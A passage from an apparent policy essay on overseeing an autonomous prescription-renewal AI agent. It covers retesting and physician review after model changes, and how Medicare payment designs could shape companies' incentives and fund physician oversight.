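The agent should temporarily have less autonomy after any change that can affect who gets a prescription, such as a new language model, a longer drug list or a lower threshold for renewing without a doctor. The company should repeat the standard tests before releasing the change and have physicians approve the first few hundred affected cases. It could correct a spelling mistake on a screen without asking anyone. The supplier of the model would also have to announce changes in advance or let the company keep using the tested version, because otherwise the agent could change without the company knowing.

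Payment affects how carefully companies follow these rules. If Medicare paid a fee for each renewal, a company would earn more by approving doubtful cases, and each physician review would reduce its profit. The roadmap instead proposes paying for outcomes in areas such as chronic disease. This would reward a company for lowering the woman's blood pressure, but it could also lead companies to avoid patients whose pressure is hard to control, unless Medicare paid more for them. Nonalgorithmic reports that a draft bill from Senator Bill Cassidy would have Medicare test payment for AI that performs a clinical function on its own.

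Medicare would also have to decide how much to pay for autonomous care. Bettelheim points out that it could end up paying rates based on doctors' labour for services that need much less of it. But if Medicare paid only the cost of running the software, the rates wouldn't cover the physicians who take referrals, check samples of the agent's work and step in when it stops. The payment should therefore cover those physicians, and Medicare should make it only if the company can show that they are available.
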